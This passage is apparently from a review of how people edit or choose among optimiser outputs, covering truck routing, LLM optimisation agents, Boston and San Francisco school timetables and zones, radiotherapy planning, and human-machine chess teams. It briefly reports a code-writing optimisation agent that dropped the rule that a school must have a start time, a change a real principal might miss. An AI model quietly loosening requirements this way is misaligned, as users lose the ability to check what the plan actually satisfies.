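People can also help a computer improve a solution. Scott, Lesh and Klau (2001), in *Investigating Human-Computer Optimization*, studied a program at Mitsubishi Electric that plans delivery truck routes for 100 customers. The user looks at a map of the current routes and marks which customers the program may move to another truck. The program then searches only those moves, so it can examine them more thoroughly.

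Three experienced users tried this on ten schedules. The researchers had picked five schedules that the program could improve without guidance in two minutes, and five that it couldn't. With the users' guidance, the program found improvements in 63% of attempts overall and in about a quarter of attempts on the five difficult schedules. Guided searches did better than unguided ones for the first 30 to 40 seconds, but after two minutes only one user's guided searches were still ahead. Two novices later tried about 40 schedules each, and their guided searches improved 68% of them, compared with 56% for unguided searches.

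The users were better at judging when to stop a search than at choosing which customers to move. When they controlled how long an unguided search ran, they stopped it after just under a minute on average, with 74% to 81% of the improvement that two minutes would have brought. Always stopping at 60 seconds would have brought 68%. When they picked individual customers to move, only 9% to 19% of their picks were right, compared with 11% for picking at random. One user complained that finding the best customer to move was "what the computer is good at".

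These figures are rough because they come from only five users. They also measure success by the number of trucks and the distance driven, both of which were in the model. So they show that people could help a 2001 computer optimise, though this help matters less with modern computers. They don't show that people added value that the model left out, but the same controls would let them do so. For example, a dispatcher who knows that a customer trusts one driver can keep that customer on the driver's route without explaining why.

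Editing may also help people judge how far to trust the software. Liu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting the Problem-Solving Loop*, report that in two earlier controlled studies, people who could change solutions themselves had better-calibrated trust in the optimiser. Feedback about how the optimiser was solving the problem made people trust it too much. The benefit of editing makes sense, because someone who has tried and failed to improve a plan has a reason to believe it is good.

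### Conversations with optimisation agents

Language models have made editing much easier because an evaluator can now describe a change in ordinary words and get new results within minutes. An optimisation agent is a language model that can change an optimisation problem, run the software that solves it, and explain the solution. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, tested such agents on a simplified version of San Francisco's school timetable. Each of ten schools could start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, which gives 59,049 possible schedules.

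A language model played all 436 evaluators, including parents, principals and transport coordinators. Each evaluator had a formula for valuing schedules, which combined the start time of one school, the largest number of students starting at once, and the average change from current start times. It had to describe what it wanted as a person in its role would, without revealing the formula. A trial succeeded if it produced a schedule with the highest value the formula allowed.

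| Interaction | Success with vague evaluators | Success with precise evaluators | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request and one answer | 15.6% | 17.9% | 16.7% |
| The same, with everything stated in advance | 19.3% | 33.5% | 26.3% |
| Conversation | 56.9% | 73.4% | 65.1% |

Even precise evaluators who tried to state everything in advance failed two times out of three, partly because they often mentioned a concern only after seeing a schedule that violated it. For example, an evaluator might ask for a later start and object to crowded buses only when a schedule put too many students in the same slot. Real stakeholders in San Francisco did the same, so the simulation is at least plausible on this point.

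This is strong support for letting people respond to a plan, but it doesn't show that editing is better than choosing. The conversations lasted 6.5 turns on average, and Drossman and colleagues counted the best schedule that came up at any point. So a longer conversation also gave the evaluator more schedules to choose from. Drossman and colleagues did not test a single answer containing six different schedules, which might have achieved part of the same gain.

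The agent in the table edited a schedule by fixing or forbidding a school's start time, changing the weights of the objectives, setting a limit on one of them, or removing an earlier restriction. The software then rescheduled all ten schools, so one request could lead to a very different schedule, as in the bus example.

Agents that wrote their own code had more freedom but did worse. One with the same background information succeeded in 55% of conversations. In one conversation, it offered to leave some schools without a start time. The simulated principal accepted, and the agent dropped the rule that one of the schools must have a start time. A real principal might also miss such a change. Planners can avoid this risk of editing through a language model by offering a set of options instead and checking every plan before anyone sees it.

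Ceyhan compared ParetoChat, which returns one solution per request, with two older methods that can return several. In the reference-point method, the evaluator enters a target for each objective. In NIMBUS, it marks which objectives should improve and which may get worse. The evaluator was again a language model. It could not see its value function and could learn about it only by having solutions scored. The tests included knapsack problems with three or four objectives. These are the results when the evaluator's value was a weighted sum of the objectives, with 30 runs for each method and problem type.

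| Method | Solutions seen, three objectives | Runs that found the best solution | Solutions seen, four objectives | Runs that found the best solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference point | 18.1 | 7 | 19.5 | 14 |
| NIMBUS | 17.8 | 0 | 14.8 | 3 |
| ParetoChat | 6.1 | 1 | 5.6 | 5 |
| ParetoChat, longer sessions | 10.9 | 9 | 10.9 | 7 |

Except in the longer sessions, the evaluator made a similar number of requests with each method, between six and eight on average. The reference-point method found the best solution more often than ParetoChat on these problems, but the evaluator had to look at about three times as many solutions. NIMBUS showed nearly as many solutions as the reference-point method and did no better than ParetoChat, so showing more solutions per request is not enough by itself to get better results. On simpler problems with two objectives, ParetoChat found the best solution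 in 15 runs, the reference-point method in 7 and NIMBUS in 22.

The methods also differ in how the evaluator expresses a preference, so we can't attribute the results to the number of solutions alone. They suggest a trade-off between the evaluator's reading time and the quality of the result. A planner could adjust this trade-off by making the conversation longer or showing more solutions at each step.

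A simulated evaluator leaves out most of what makes the question difficult. In both studies, everything the evaluator valued depended on quantities the software could already compute, so the evaluator had no unmodelled values or tacit knowledge to draw on. Drossman and colleagues also gave their evaluators a tool that checked each schedule against the formula, which parents don't have. Real people also get tired, and Ceyhan cites Korhonen and Wallenius (1997), who observe that the solution people select may depend on where they start and which alternatives they see along the way. If so, conversations with real people may work less well than these figures suggest, particularly when they begin with a single plan.

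### Choosing first, then editing

An evaluator can choose a very different plan from among the alternatives and then edit it to fix the details. For most high-stakes problems, it makes sense to do both in that order.

1. Show the evaluator a few clearly different near-optimal plans, including the optimum, before asking for any changes.
2. Ask which one they would prefer once its small faults were fixed.
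3. Ask what they want to keep and what they want to change.
4. Lock the parts they want to keep, and have the program plan the rest again within the slack.
5. Show the new plan beside the previous one, with both costs and all the differences marked.
6. If no acceptable version exists, unlock some parts or return to the other plans.

Liu and colleagues recommend most of the tools this requires. They want software to keep a gallery of solutions, generate new ones that differ from those already in it, show solutions side by side, and let users lock the good parts of a solution before solving the rest again. Their recommendations build on earlier work with health professionals who plan radiation treatment for prostate cancer. Most of the existing tools the team reviewed had neither a gallery nor side-by-side comparison. Ten people tried the team's system on delivery routes and found it highly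 usable, but the study did not compare it with a system that offered only choosing or only editing.

Whether evaluators see the alternatives before or after editing matters because of anchoring. An evaluator who has spent an hour improving one plan has a reason to defend it, and will probably judge the alternatives by how well they match it. If they see the alternatives first, they spend that hour on a plan they chose from several.

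Evaluators should also know before they choose that they can ask for changes afterwards. Otherwise they may reject the best plan because of a fault that is quick to fix. For example, a resident might reject an excellent sewage plan because it puts one treatment plant beside a school, and settle for a mediocre plan with no obvious faults.

Seeing several plans also makes edits easier to describe, because people can refer to them. Ceyhan's user asked for "a solution between 2 and 3", which is much simpler than giving each of the three objectives a weight. In the heating-control experiment, more than a third of the substantial suggestions from people who saw all three versions borrowed an idea from another version. One person wanted the current temperature on the main screen because the version with drop-down lists had it there. The total number of suggestions didn't rise significantly, but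 these borrowed ideas are easy for a designer to follow.

An evaluator who already likes a plan and can name its one fault doesn't need the full procedure and should just ask for the change. But if several reasonable requests in a row turn out to have unacceptable drawbacks, as they did for the councillor with the northern schools, the parts of the plan probably depend on one another, and the planner should show a different plan.

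## Evidence from school planning and radiotherapy

The operations researchers Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin helped Boston and San Francisco plan new school start times. In Boston, they helped the district find the timetable that best met a list of agreed objectives, but the district dropped it after parents protested. In San Francisco, they let officials explore thousands of near-optimal timetables, and all the city's schools moved to the one the officials picked. Few public decisions come closer to a test of offering several solutions instead of one, although the two cities differed in much more than the method.

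### Boston's optimised timetable

A bus that drops off pupils at one school at 7:30 can serve another school at 8:30, so a district can save money by spreading out its start times. In *From School Buses to Start Times*, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) describe a district that spent over a tenth of its $1 billion budget on transport and had not changed most start times since 1990. About three-quarters of its high school students started before 8:00, which is too early for most teenagers to get enough sleep. Elementary schools also tended to start later in richer neighbourhoods.

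Their model first computes several sets of bus routes for each school, then picks one set per school so that the schools can share as many buses as possible. In their experiments, choosing between two sets per school, instead of using only the best one, improved the results by 20%. Routes that are ideal for one school may leave its buses in the wrong place for the next. This is Brill's argument on a small scale, since a school's second-best routes are worse only on a score that ignores the other schools.

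The model then gives every pair of schools a penalty for each pair of start times, depending on how easily one bus could serve both. To reduce the sum of these penalties, the program picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while the other schools keep theirs, and repeats this until nothing improves. If it changes n schools at a time, the final timetable can be improved only by changing more than n schools at once. A councillor who edits one school at a time can get stuck in the same way, but the program can start again from many random timetables, which a councillor has no time to do.

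From 2016 the district asked residents what they valued, and settled on four main objectives: fewer high school students starting before 8:00, fewer elementary students finishing after 4:00, priority for schools with many special education students, and savings on buses that could go to classrooms. The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs between such objectives. The district compared several scenarios and chose the one labelled "Optimal". It would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6% and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%, and freed up to $18 million for classrooms.

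Officials in Boston had a choice, but they presented only one timetable to the families affected. According to WBUR (2017), 105 of the city's 125 schools would have had new times, and some younger children would have started at 7:15. Boston magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won’t Change Start Times in 2018* adds that some would have finished as early as 1:15. GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017) reports that parents pointed out they would have to pay for more after-school care. Some schools would have started about two hours earlier than before, and in CBS News' *Boston Schools Cancel New Start Times After Protests* a group of parents called the plan "an assault on working families". The Boston branch of the civil rights organisation NAACP and other groups objected that the changes would disproportionately harm families of color, according to Metro's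 *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times*.

The Boston School Committee voted unanimously on December 6, 2017, but on December 22 Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the timetable, writing that it had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended. Accounts differ on what the committee had approved. Boston magazine reports that it adopted the timetable itself. Bertsimas and colleagues describe a policy that future timetables should optimise the agreed criteria, and Chang's letter, printed in Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke* (2017), also refers to a policy. If the committee voted only on criteria, its unanimity is easier to understand, because a person can support later starts for teenagers and still reject a timetable that sends a six-year-old home at 1:15.

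The four main objectives penalised late finishes for elementary pupils but not very early finishes. They also didn't penalise large changes, so a two-hour move could score as well as a ten-minute one. Bertsimas and colleagues replied that the district could model the parents' concerns as further objectives. That would work well for the size of a change, which is easy to measure. But the district had been consulting people since 2016, and how strongly families felt about this became clear only once there was a finished timetable.

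Some protest was probably unavoidable. In a district survey, families and staff tended to favour start times between 8:00 and 8:30, but they disagreed widely, even within the same school. At one elementary school that started at 7:30, only 17% of parents chose that time as their favourite. By the model's estimate, raising the district's satisfaction score by a single point could require dozens more buses. Poorer families were less likely to answer the survey, so a timetable that followed the answers closely would have favoured better-off families.

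### Thousands of timetables in San Francisco

San Francisco's chief of school operations contacted Delarue in December 2020. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, the city's public schools then started at as many as 18 different times. A 2019 state law required middle schools to start no earlier than 8:00 and high schools no earlier than 8:30, and the district had until autumn 2022 to comply.

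Delarue, Martin and their colleague Zhen Lian looked for timetables that were "good enough" instead of the best. They replaced the detailed bus model with a much simpler estimate of transport costs. The new program could produce a timetable in tens of seconds, while the Boston program had needed 30 minutes. A rougher estimate may rank two similar timetables wrongly, but this matters little if people will choose among the good ones for other reasons.

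With three possible start times and 133 schools, there are about 10⁶³ possible timetables. The researchers narrowed these down to a few thousand good ones and built a tool in a Google spreadsheet, where officials could tick boxes for their requirements and see the best timetables that met them. Their approach is based directly on Hop, Skip and Jump. Their paper on the project, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, cites the 1982 article by Brill, Chang and Hopkins.

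Nobody can read a few thousand timetables, so officials have to filter them. Suppose a spreadsheet holds 5,000 timetables and each requirement rules out two-thirds of those that remain. After five requirements, about 20 timetables are left, which is a manageable number. After eight, there is probably nothing left, even though a suitable timetable may exist outside the collection. A fast program can then search again with all eight requirements.

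Filtering also differs from the choice Li and Zhu describe, in which an evaluator looks at five plans and picks one. An official who ticks a box already knows what to ask for. Tacit knowledge and new objections can affect the choice only when the official looks at a timetable that passes the filter and finds something wrong with it.

### Why two teams stall

The San Francisco team started from what an earlier abstract of *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* calls a "chicken-and-egg dilemma". Officials know what a school district needs but can't compute timetables. Researchers can compute them but can't optimise until officials state their objectives, which officials can't do well until they have seen some timetables.

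The paper includes a simple mathematical model of two teams with complementary skills and a shared goal. When each team needs the other's progress before it can continue, both spend much of their time waiting. The researchers conclude that making the teams less dependent on each other helps more than making either of them more productive.

Suppose officials take three working days to study a timetable and decide what to change, wait two days for the next meeting, and then wait five more while the researchers revise the model. Each round takes ten days, so twelve rounds take 120, or about six months. If the researchers worked twice as fast, each round would still take seven and a half days, and the project would take 90. If they instead kept their old pace but gave officials a tool that could handle nine of the twelve requests, those nine rounds would take three days each and the other three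 would take ten, for a total of 57 days.

The San Francisco project took about four months from the first call to the new timetable. The researchers, quoted by UVA Darden, said that "it is more important to invest in better interactive tools than faster optimization ..." This seems a fair warning to people who work on faster algorithms, but good interactive tools are hard to separate from fast algorithms. Speed helped because it let officials work without the researchers. An official would not have got far with a spreadsheet that took half an hour to produce each result.

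### What the new timetable achieved

In August 2021, San Francisco's schools reopened with the new timetable. SFUSD's *Full Fall 2021 Return with New Bell Schedules* (2021) had announced that every school would start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. The state law allowed only schools for younger children to use the earliest time. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* puts the savings on transport at more than $5 million a year and describes the project as the first in the United States in which optimisation led to new school start times.

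The savings show that the district kept some of the benefits of optimisation while letting officials choose, but not that choosing was worthwhile. The researchers measured the savings against the old timetable, and a program that returned only the cheapest timetable should have saved at least as much. Any benefit of choosing must come from things the cost doesn't measure. For example, many neighbouring elementary schools now finish at the same time, so their teachers can train together. If officials asked for this only after exploring some timetables, it is the kind of preference that a set of options should help people discover. If they asked for it at the beginning, an ordinary constraint would have been enough.

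The best evidence on how much people liked the timetable comes from a survey the district ran in spring 2022. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that a majority of nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff approved of the changes. Shrey Patel's poster *Surprise?* gives satisfaction scores from a survey of mostly parents, from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied).

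| Respondents | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Everyone who answered the question | 3.26 |
| Parents who got their first choice of start time | 4.09 |
| Parents who got their second choice | 2.73 |
| Parents who got their third choice | 1.84 |

The average is only slightly above neutral. The survey received 6,304 responses, 531 of which left the question blank, so the figure of nearly 28,000 may count the people the district invited. Response rates ranged from under 10% at some schools to almost 50% at others. Patel reweighted the answers to match the district's population, but this changed the average by at most 0.04.

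Satisfaction depended heavily on whether parents got the time they wanted. If the three groups of parents cover nearly everyone who answered, between 39% and 63% got their first choice. With only three start times, any timetable would give many families their first choice and disappoint many others. The average of 3.26 therefore doesn't show whether officials picked a better timetable than the cheapest one. People also construct some of their preferences, so after a year of 8:40 starts a parent may have come to prefer 8:40.

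The average also hides differences between groups. Asian respondents gave an average of 3.41, African American respondents 2.98 and American Indian or Alaskan Native respondents 2.90. Groups in Boston had warned about harm to families of color, and a better way of choosing does not remove that problem if the people using it give the harm little attention. Patel also estimates that satisfaction fell by 0.031 points for every minute a school moved later, or almost a full point for half an hour. The teenagers who gained most from later starts would not appear in these figures, because SFUSD sent the survey only to families and staff of elementary and kindergarten-to-eighth-grade schools.

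*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in which the journal's editors summarise the San Francisco paper, credits the project with improving satisfaction. The 2022 survey can't establish this by itself because it measured opinion of the new timetable only after the change. It does show that most respondents found the timetable tolerable, a level of acceptance that Boston's plan did not reach.

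### Comparing the two cities

The number of timetables offered may not explain why Boston, which offered one, failed and San Francisco, which offered thousands, succeeded. Drossman and colleagues, who include Martin, attribute Boston's failure to people feeling excluded from the process. That is plausible, but several other things could explain the difference.

| | Boston, 2017 | San Francisco, 2021 |
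|---|---|---|
| Time to compute one timetable | 30 minutes | Tens of seconds |
| What officials could compare | Several scenarios | Thousands of timetables |
| Schools with new times | 105 of 125 | All 133 |
| State law requiring later starts | No | Yes |
| Schools before the change | Open as usual | Online |

The law alone might explain much of the difference. San Francisco had to change many of its start times, so opponents could not simply defend the old timetable, as they did in Boston. The school closures also mattered, because many San Francisco parents were going to rebuild their routines in August 2021 whatever the timetable, whereas a Boston parent with a job and a childminder arranged around a 9:30 start had something definite to lose. Delarue called the closures "an opportunity to start with a clean slate".

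The researchers had also learned from Boston that a two-hour change could cause a plan to fail, and they could have used this knowledge even if they had offered San Francisco only one timetable. There is no comparison group, because no similar district used the same software at the same time to produce a single timetable. Two cities are too few to separate the effect of offering several timetables from the effects of the law, the pandemic and the researchers' experience.

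It is also somewhat unclear who made the choice. Drossman and colleagues write that the San Francisco tools let principals, parents, administrators and transport coordinators explore the possibilities. INFORMS and UVA Darden mainly describe district leaders and policymakers using them. An official who knows a great deal about bus depots and teachers' contracts may still not notice that a timetable would make a single parent lose her job. If only officials use the tool, what parents know can affect the choice only through those officials.

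I think the safest conclusion is about feasibility.

 A large school district can let its own staff choose among near-optimal timetables, finish within months and still save millions of dollars.

### Drawing school zones in San Francisco

The same district's second project concerns which schools children may attend. In December 2020, its Board of Education approved a policy that divides the city into zones with several schools each. Families would apply to ordinary elementary programmes only within their zone. The board wanted diverse schools, shorter journeys and less uncertainty for parents. The first two aims conflict because rich and poor families live in different parts of San Francisco. The board did not set the zone boundaries, which postponed the hardest arguments.

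In *Optimization Meets Participation*, Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer describe how they helped people in the district explore possible maps. A participant states constraints, a program draws zones that meet them, and the participant looks at the map and revises the constraints. After several rounds, the participant has several good maps with different trade-offs. The program then simulates which schools families would choose within each zone, since a diverse zone can still contain segregated schools.

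People struggled to state all their important constraints at the start. Many of these concerned particular places, such as a highway or a hill that separates two neighbourhoods. The program already had a rule to keep each zone in one piece. Let x(u, z) be 1 if a small area u belongs to zone z, and 0 if it doesn't. Each zone has a central area, and the rule for the other areas is

x(u, z) ≤ the sum of x(v, z) over all neighbours v of u that are no further from the centre of z

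An area can therefore join a zone only if a neighbouring area at least as close to the centre also belongs to it. A zone can obey this rule and still leave a steep hill between a child and the school, but somebody who knows the hill will see the problem on a map at once.

The project also gives a real example of good plans that differ greatly from each other. Schools occupy less than 1% of the city's census blocks, so moving one school to another zone can upset the balance of pupils and places in both zones. Jeloudar and colleagues note that methods that make one small change after another can fail for this reason.

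Participants also had to decide how many zones to have. In simulations, maps with six large zones left fewer high-poverty schools and a smaller share of historically under-served students attending them. Maps with 18 small zones did no better on segregation than the current policy, but tended to keep children closer to home. A program can't determine which is better, but it can keep people from arguing for a map that offers both benefits when none exists.

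The district planned to introduce the zones in 2024–25 but has delayed them beyond 2026–27. Jeloudar and colleagues attribute the delay to the district's circumstances, so it isn't evidence against their method. But until the zones are introduced, we have evidence only about how people form and express preferences, and can't know whether families will accept the final map or whether the schools will become more diverse.

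### Two ways to plan radiation treatment

Hospitals plan radiation treatments every week, whereas a city changes its school timetable once in a generation. Researchers can also plan the same patient's treatment twice and compare the results. The goal is to give a tumour enough radiation to destroy it while sparing the organs around it. A beam aimed at a throat tumour, for example, may also damage the salivary glands and leave the patient with a permanently dry mouth.

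Usually, a planner gives each goal a weight, and a program computes the beam intensities that score best. The physician looks at the resulting dose and might ask for less radiation to one gland. The planner changes the weights and runs the program again, and they repeat this until the physician is satisfied or they run out of time. This is local editing, but it also has the two-team problem, because the physician knows what the patient needs and the planner knows how to work the software.

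In multicriteria planning, the program computes a set of Pareto-optimal plans in advance. The physician or planner then moves a slider for each goal, and the screen shows the new dose almost immediately. They can see, for example, how reducing the dose to the gland changes the dose to the tumour and the spinal cord.

The program responds quickly because it blends plans it has already computed. Suppose plan A gives a salivary gland an average dose of 20 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) and the spinal cord a maximum of 44. Plan B gives the gland an average of 30 and the cord a maximum of 36. If each beam's intensity is set halfway between the two plans, every point in the body receives a dose halfway between. The gland's average is then exactly 25 gray, and the cord's maximum is at most 40. The maximum is lower than 40 if the two plans put their highest dose in different parts of the cord.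 School timetables can't be blended this way, which is one reason sliders suit radiotherapy better than bus schedules.

These plans are all optimal by the goals already in the program, so physicians mainly add their judgement of how much each goal matters. That judgement may well be tacit, since few physicians could say how many gray to the spinal cord are as bad as one gray to the salivary gland. They can also notice an awkward patch of high dose that none of the goals covers. But the program discards any plan that does slightly worse on its goals and better on something they omit, so studies of this method don't test the inferior-region argument.

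Craft and colleagues (2012), in *Improved Planning Time and Plan Quality Through Multicriteria Optimization for Intensity-Modulated Radiotherapy*, studied ten patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, five with brain tumours and five with pancreatic cancer. Each patient had one plan made in the usual way and another made by the multicriteria method. The multicriteria method took 12 minutes on average, compared with 135 for the usual method, though physicians spent more time on it, 8.6 minutes instead of 4.8. Three weeks later, the treating physician compared the two plans without knowing which was which, and preferred the multicriteria plan for all ten patients.

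If the two methods were equally good, ten preferences in a row would happen about once in a thousand times. But the judge was the physician who had helped make both plans. The result shows that physicians got closer to what they wanted, which is what an option set should achieve. It doesn't show that other physicians would agree. It also doesn't show that patients would do better, because they all received the usual plan.

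Independent judges were less impressed in a larger study. In *Multicriteria Optimization Enables Less Experienced Planners to Efficiently Produce High Quality Treatment Plans in Head and Neck Cancer Radiotherapy* (Kierkels et al., 2015), novice planners made multicriteria plans for 20 patients who already had conventional plans. Two expert physicians rated all the plans without knowing how each was made. The conventional plans averaged 3.8 out of 5 and the multicriteria plans 3.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The novices took an average of 43 minutes per plan, compared with about 205 minutes of hands-on work for a conventional plan.

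The novices' plans also gave the salivary gland on the side away from the tumour an average of 23.0 gray, down from 28.1. By a standard estimate, this would mean fewer patients with a dry mouth. The experts' ratings did not reflect this improvement. The experts may have seen drawbacks elsewhere in the plans, or a five-point scale may be too coarse to show it. The two kinds of plan also came from different companies' software, so the method of choosing may not be the only cause of the differences in time and dose.

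Müller and colleagues (2017), in *Multicriteria Plan Optimization in the Hands of Physicians*, avoided much of this problem. Professional planners had already made multicriteria plans for 12 patients with brain tumours and 10 with prostate cancer. Physicians then moved the sliders themselves to make a second plan for each patient. The two sets of plans were of similar quality, and in blinded comparisons physicians had no statistically significant preference for either. But the physicians made different trade-offs from the planners. Their prostate plans spared the bladder and rectum more from the highest doses, while their brain plans gave more radiation to both the tumour and the brainstem.

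Both sets of plans came from the multicriteria method, so this study compares plans steered by physicians with plans steered by planners. Physicians did not clearly prefer the plans that physicians had steered, which counts against the idea that the person with the medical knowledge must always choose directly. A planner who has worked with the same physicians for years may know their preferences well. Planners spent less time on each case when physicians operated the sliders, and for brain tumours the physicians' own time fell by about 30%. Saving time is a good reason to adopt the method even if the plans are no better, and it is the benefit these three studies support most strongly.

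## How well people select among options produced by machines

The radiotherapy studies compared plans guided by different people or made by different methods. A harder test compares the person's selection with the program's first choice. If the first choice did just as well, the person gained nothing by choosing, at least on what the study measured. If people do no better than a random pick from the list, any benefit must come from how the program made the list.

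People can also do better with a machine's help than without it, yet still do worse than the machine alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of research on chess, uses "augmentation" for an improvement over the unaided person and reserves "synergy" for a team that beats its stronger member. Suppose a doctor reads 70% of X-rays correctly, a program reads 90%, and the doctor reads 85% with the program's list of suggestions. The list helps the doctor, but patients would be better off with the program alone.

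### Choosing between two chess programs

In 1985 Ingo Althöfer, a German mathematics student who played club chess, formed a team with two chess computers. He called it the Dreihirn, or 3-Hirn ("three-brain"), and set out its rules in *The "Dreihirn"* (Althöfer, 1985). He entered the position into both machines and stopped them when he thought they had computed for long enough. If they proposed the same move, he had to play it. If they proposed different moves, he had to choose one of the two.

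The idea came partly from architecture, where a jury picks one of several designs for a stadium. Althöfer had also noticed that chess computers of the time detected short tactical threats but played aimlessly in quiet positions. In 1984 the master David Levy had beaten the world computer chess champion by keeping the position closed and waiting for the computer to weaken its own position. Althöfer hoped that the machines would prevent blunders while he supplied a plan.

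In its first tournament, the team played 20 games against club players, winning 7 and losing 13. It later did much better. In *AEGON NEWS*, Whittington lists the team's results as chess ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win.

| Year | Ratings of the two programs | Games | Team's rating | Gain over the stronger program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
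| 1985 | 1500 and 1500 | 20 | 1720 | 220 |
| 1987 | 1800 and 1800 | 20 | 2100 | 300 |
| 1989 | 1960 and 2090 | 8 | 2250 | 160 |
| 1992 | 2230 and 2260 | 25 | 2500 | 240 |
| 1993 | 2250 and 2260 | 6 | 2400 | 140 |
| 1994 | 2230 and 2260 | 6 | 2550 | 290 |
| 1995 | 2450 and 2390 | 8 | 2525 | 75 |

Althöfer's own rating was between 1900 and 1950 throughout. In 1985 he would have done better playing alone, because the rules limited him to moves proposed by two much weaker machines. From 1987 the team was stronger than each of its three members, and by 1992 it was rated more than 500 points above Althöfer.

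Whittington warns that the samples are small. In 1995 the team lost 3.5 to 4.5 to the grandmaster Christopher Lutz, who was rated 2575. Turning a single loss into a win would have raised the team's rating for that match by almost 90 points, more than the whole gain in the last row. But the gain is positive in every row, which is unlikely to be luck.

Althöfer also tried other ways of making the list. In Double-Fritz with Boss, one program proposed its two best moves, and in 1996 the team beat the grandmaster Gennadi Timoshchenko by 4.5 to 3.5. In List-3-Hirn, two programs each listed several moves. Althöfer (1998) reports that this version beat Artur Yusupov, then Germany's top player, by 5 to 3 in shuffle chess, in which the pieces start in a different order. Althöfer had planned to challenge the world champion, but after this match he could not find an opponent.

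### Why a weaker player could help

In *Multiple Choice Systems for Decision Support*, Althöfer gives two reasons for the team's success. First, he could make long-term plans while the programs kept him from making careless errors. Second, he knew who his opponent was, which the programs' scores did not take into account. Against people he chose complicated positions in which they were likely to slip, and against computers he chose quiet ones in which planning mattered most.

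In a 1994 game, Althöfer's choices helped the team win from a very bad position against a program called Schach 3.0. Althöfer writes that most ordinary chess computers would probably have lost, but that he found a way to counterattack, beginning with two modest pawn moves that he picked from the proposals. He chose badly in a game from the first tournament, where one machine proposed a queen move and the other a knight move. He took the knight move because he had overlooked a queen sacrifice that then decided the game. The queen move would have left the position unclear.

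Althöfer needed some time to accept that he could not overrule the machines, but the rule eventually became a relief because he could stop looking for moves of his own and concentrate on the plan. He thought a grandmaster would find the rule too restrictive, which seems right, since a grandmaster often sees good moves that the programs did not propose. The two programs agreed about 60% of the time, so he had to choose only on the other 40% of moves.

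The single program's two best moves were often too similar to be worth choosing between. Althöfer compared this to offering someone a red Ferrari or a red Ferrari with an ashtray. Engineers using Hop, Skip and Jump had run into the same problem with sewage plans. Like them, Althöfer looked for solutions that were both good and different, and he and his colleague Walter Wenzel studied methods that find the best solutions at least a set distance apart.

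Althöfer made all the choices in these experiments himself, and no games used random picks, so the results cannot separate his judgement from the benefit of having two different programs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) made that comparison with programs in every role. One player, Maia, imitates human play at a rating of about 1900, close to Althöfer's. The other, Leela, learned only by playing against itself. When the two disagreed, a selector chose between their moves. Each team played 1,000 games against a third program.

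| Who chose the moves | Share of points won |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Random choice between the two | Between Maia's and Leela's |
| A chess program, at its best setting | 0.501 |
| A program trained to judge which player to trust | 0.544 |
| A selector that could simulate both players and the opponent | 0.799 |

Random choice did not beat Maia, so in this setting the benefit came from choosing well. Chess skill helped surprisingly little. At its deepest search, the chess program would have won 94% of the points by playing its own moves, but as a selector it never got the team much above half. Shoresh and Loewenstein think this is because it evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, although weaker players had to follow up. An expert who picks a plan for other people to carry out could make the same mistake. An engineer, for example,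 may choose a design for a sewage works that its operators lack the skill to run.

### When the program is much stronger than the person

Shoresh and Loewenstein also replaced Leela with stronger versions while keeping Maia the same. With a moderate gap between the two players, both kinds of practical selector still did better than Leela alone, but neither did in the two more lopsided teams. The selector that could simulate the game still gained a good deal in those teams, so the weaker player's moves remained useful in a few important positions, which the practical selectors couldn't identify.

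This is a fair model of what has happened to chess since Althöfer's matches. Between 2005 and 2008, teams of people and programs consistently won a series of "freestyle" tournaments, although programs were already stronger than any human player. The people on these teams could do more than pick from a list of moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein cite an analysis which found that strong tournament players did not necessarily do well on such teams. Programs have become much stronger since then. In top correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days over a single move, almost every game is now a draw. Either people no longer contribute much, or the programs play so well that almost no improvement is possible.

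*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* argues that the human contribution can shift as machines improve, for example from judging moves to managing several programs. That may be true of match preparation, but a club player choosing between a modern program's two best moves would probably weaken the program's play, because the player would sometimes reject the better move and would rarely have a good reason to.

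Chess is an unusually bad case for human selection because the program's objective, winning, covers everything its owner wants from a move. A better chess program therefore leaves less for a person to add. By contrast, a better optimiser for sewage plans still doesn't account for smell if its model omits it. So the chess results are a good reason not to ask people to improve the modelled score, but they are weak evidence about whether people can recognise value the model omits.

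### Short lists of possible answers

Larger experiments have used classifiers, programs that assign one of several labels to an image or text. Most classifiers return only the label they score highest. A classifier can instead return a prediction set, a short list of labels from which a person picks one.

A developer can use a method called conformal prediction to set the length of each list to meet a target, such as including the right label at least 90% of the time.

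1. The developer runs the classifier on 99 images with known labels that it has not seen before.
2. For each image, the developer subtracts the score of the right label from 1. The result, the misfit, is large when the classifier gave the right label a low score.
3. The developer sorts the misfits from smallest to largest and takes the 90th, because 90% of 99 + 1 is 90. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For every new image, the list contains all labels with a misfit of at most 0.8, which means a score of at least 0.2.

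For a clear photograph of a cat, the classifier might give "cat" a score of 0.97, so the list has one label. For a blurry one, it might give "cat" 0.45, "dog" 0.35 and "bear" 0.10, so the list has two labels, "cat" and "dog". The threshold is similar to slack, but the developer sets it from the classifier's past errors. The guarantee holds on average if the new images resemble the 99 old ones, but it may fail for a particular kind of image, such as very blurry ones.

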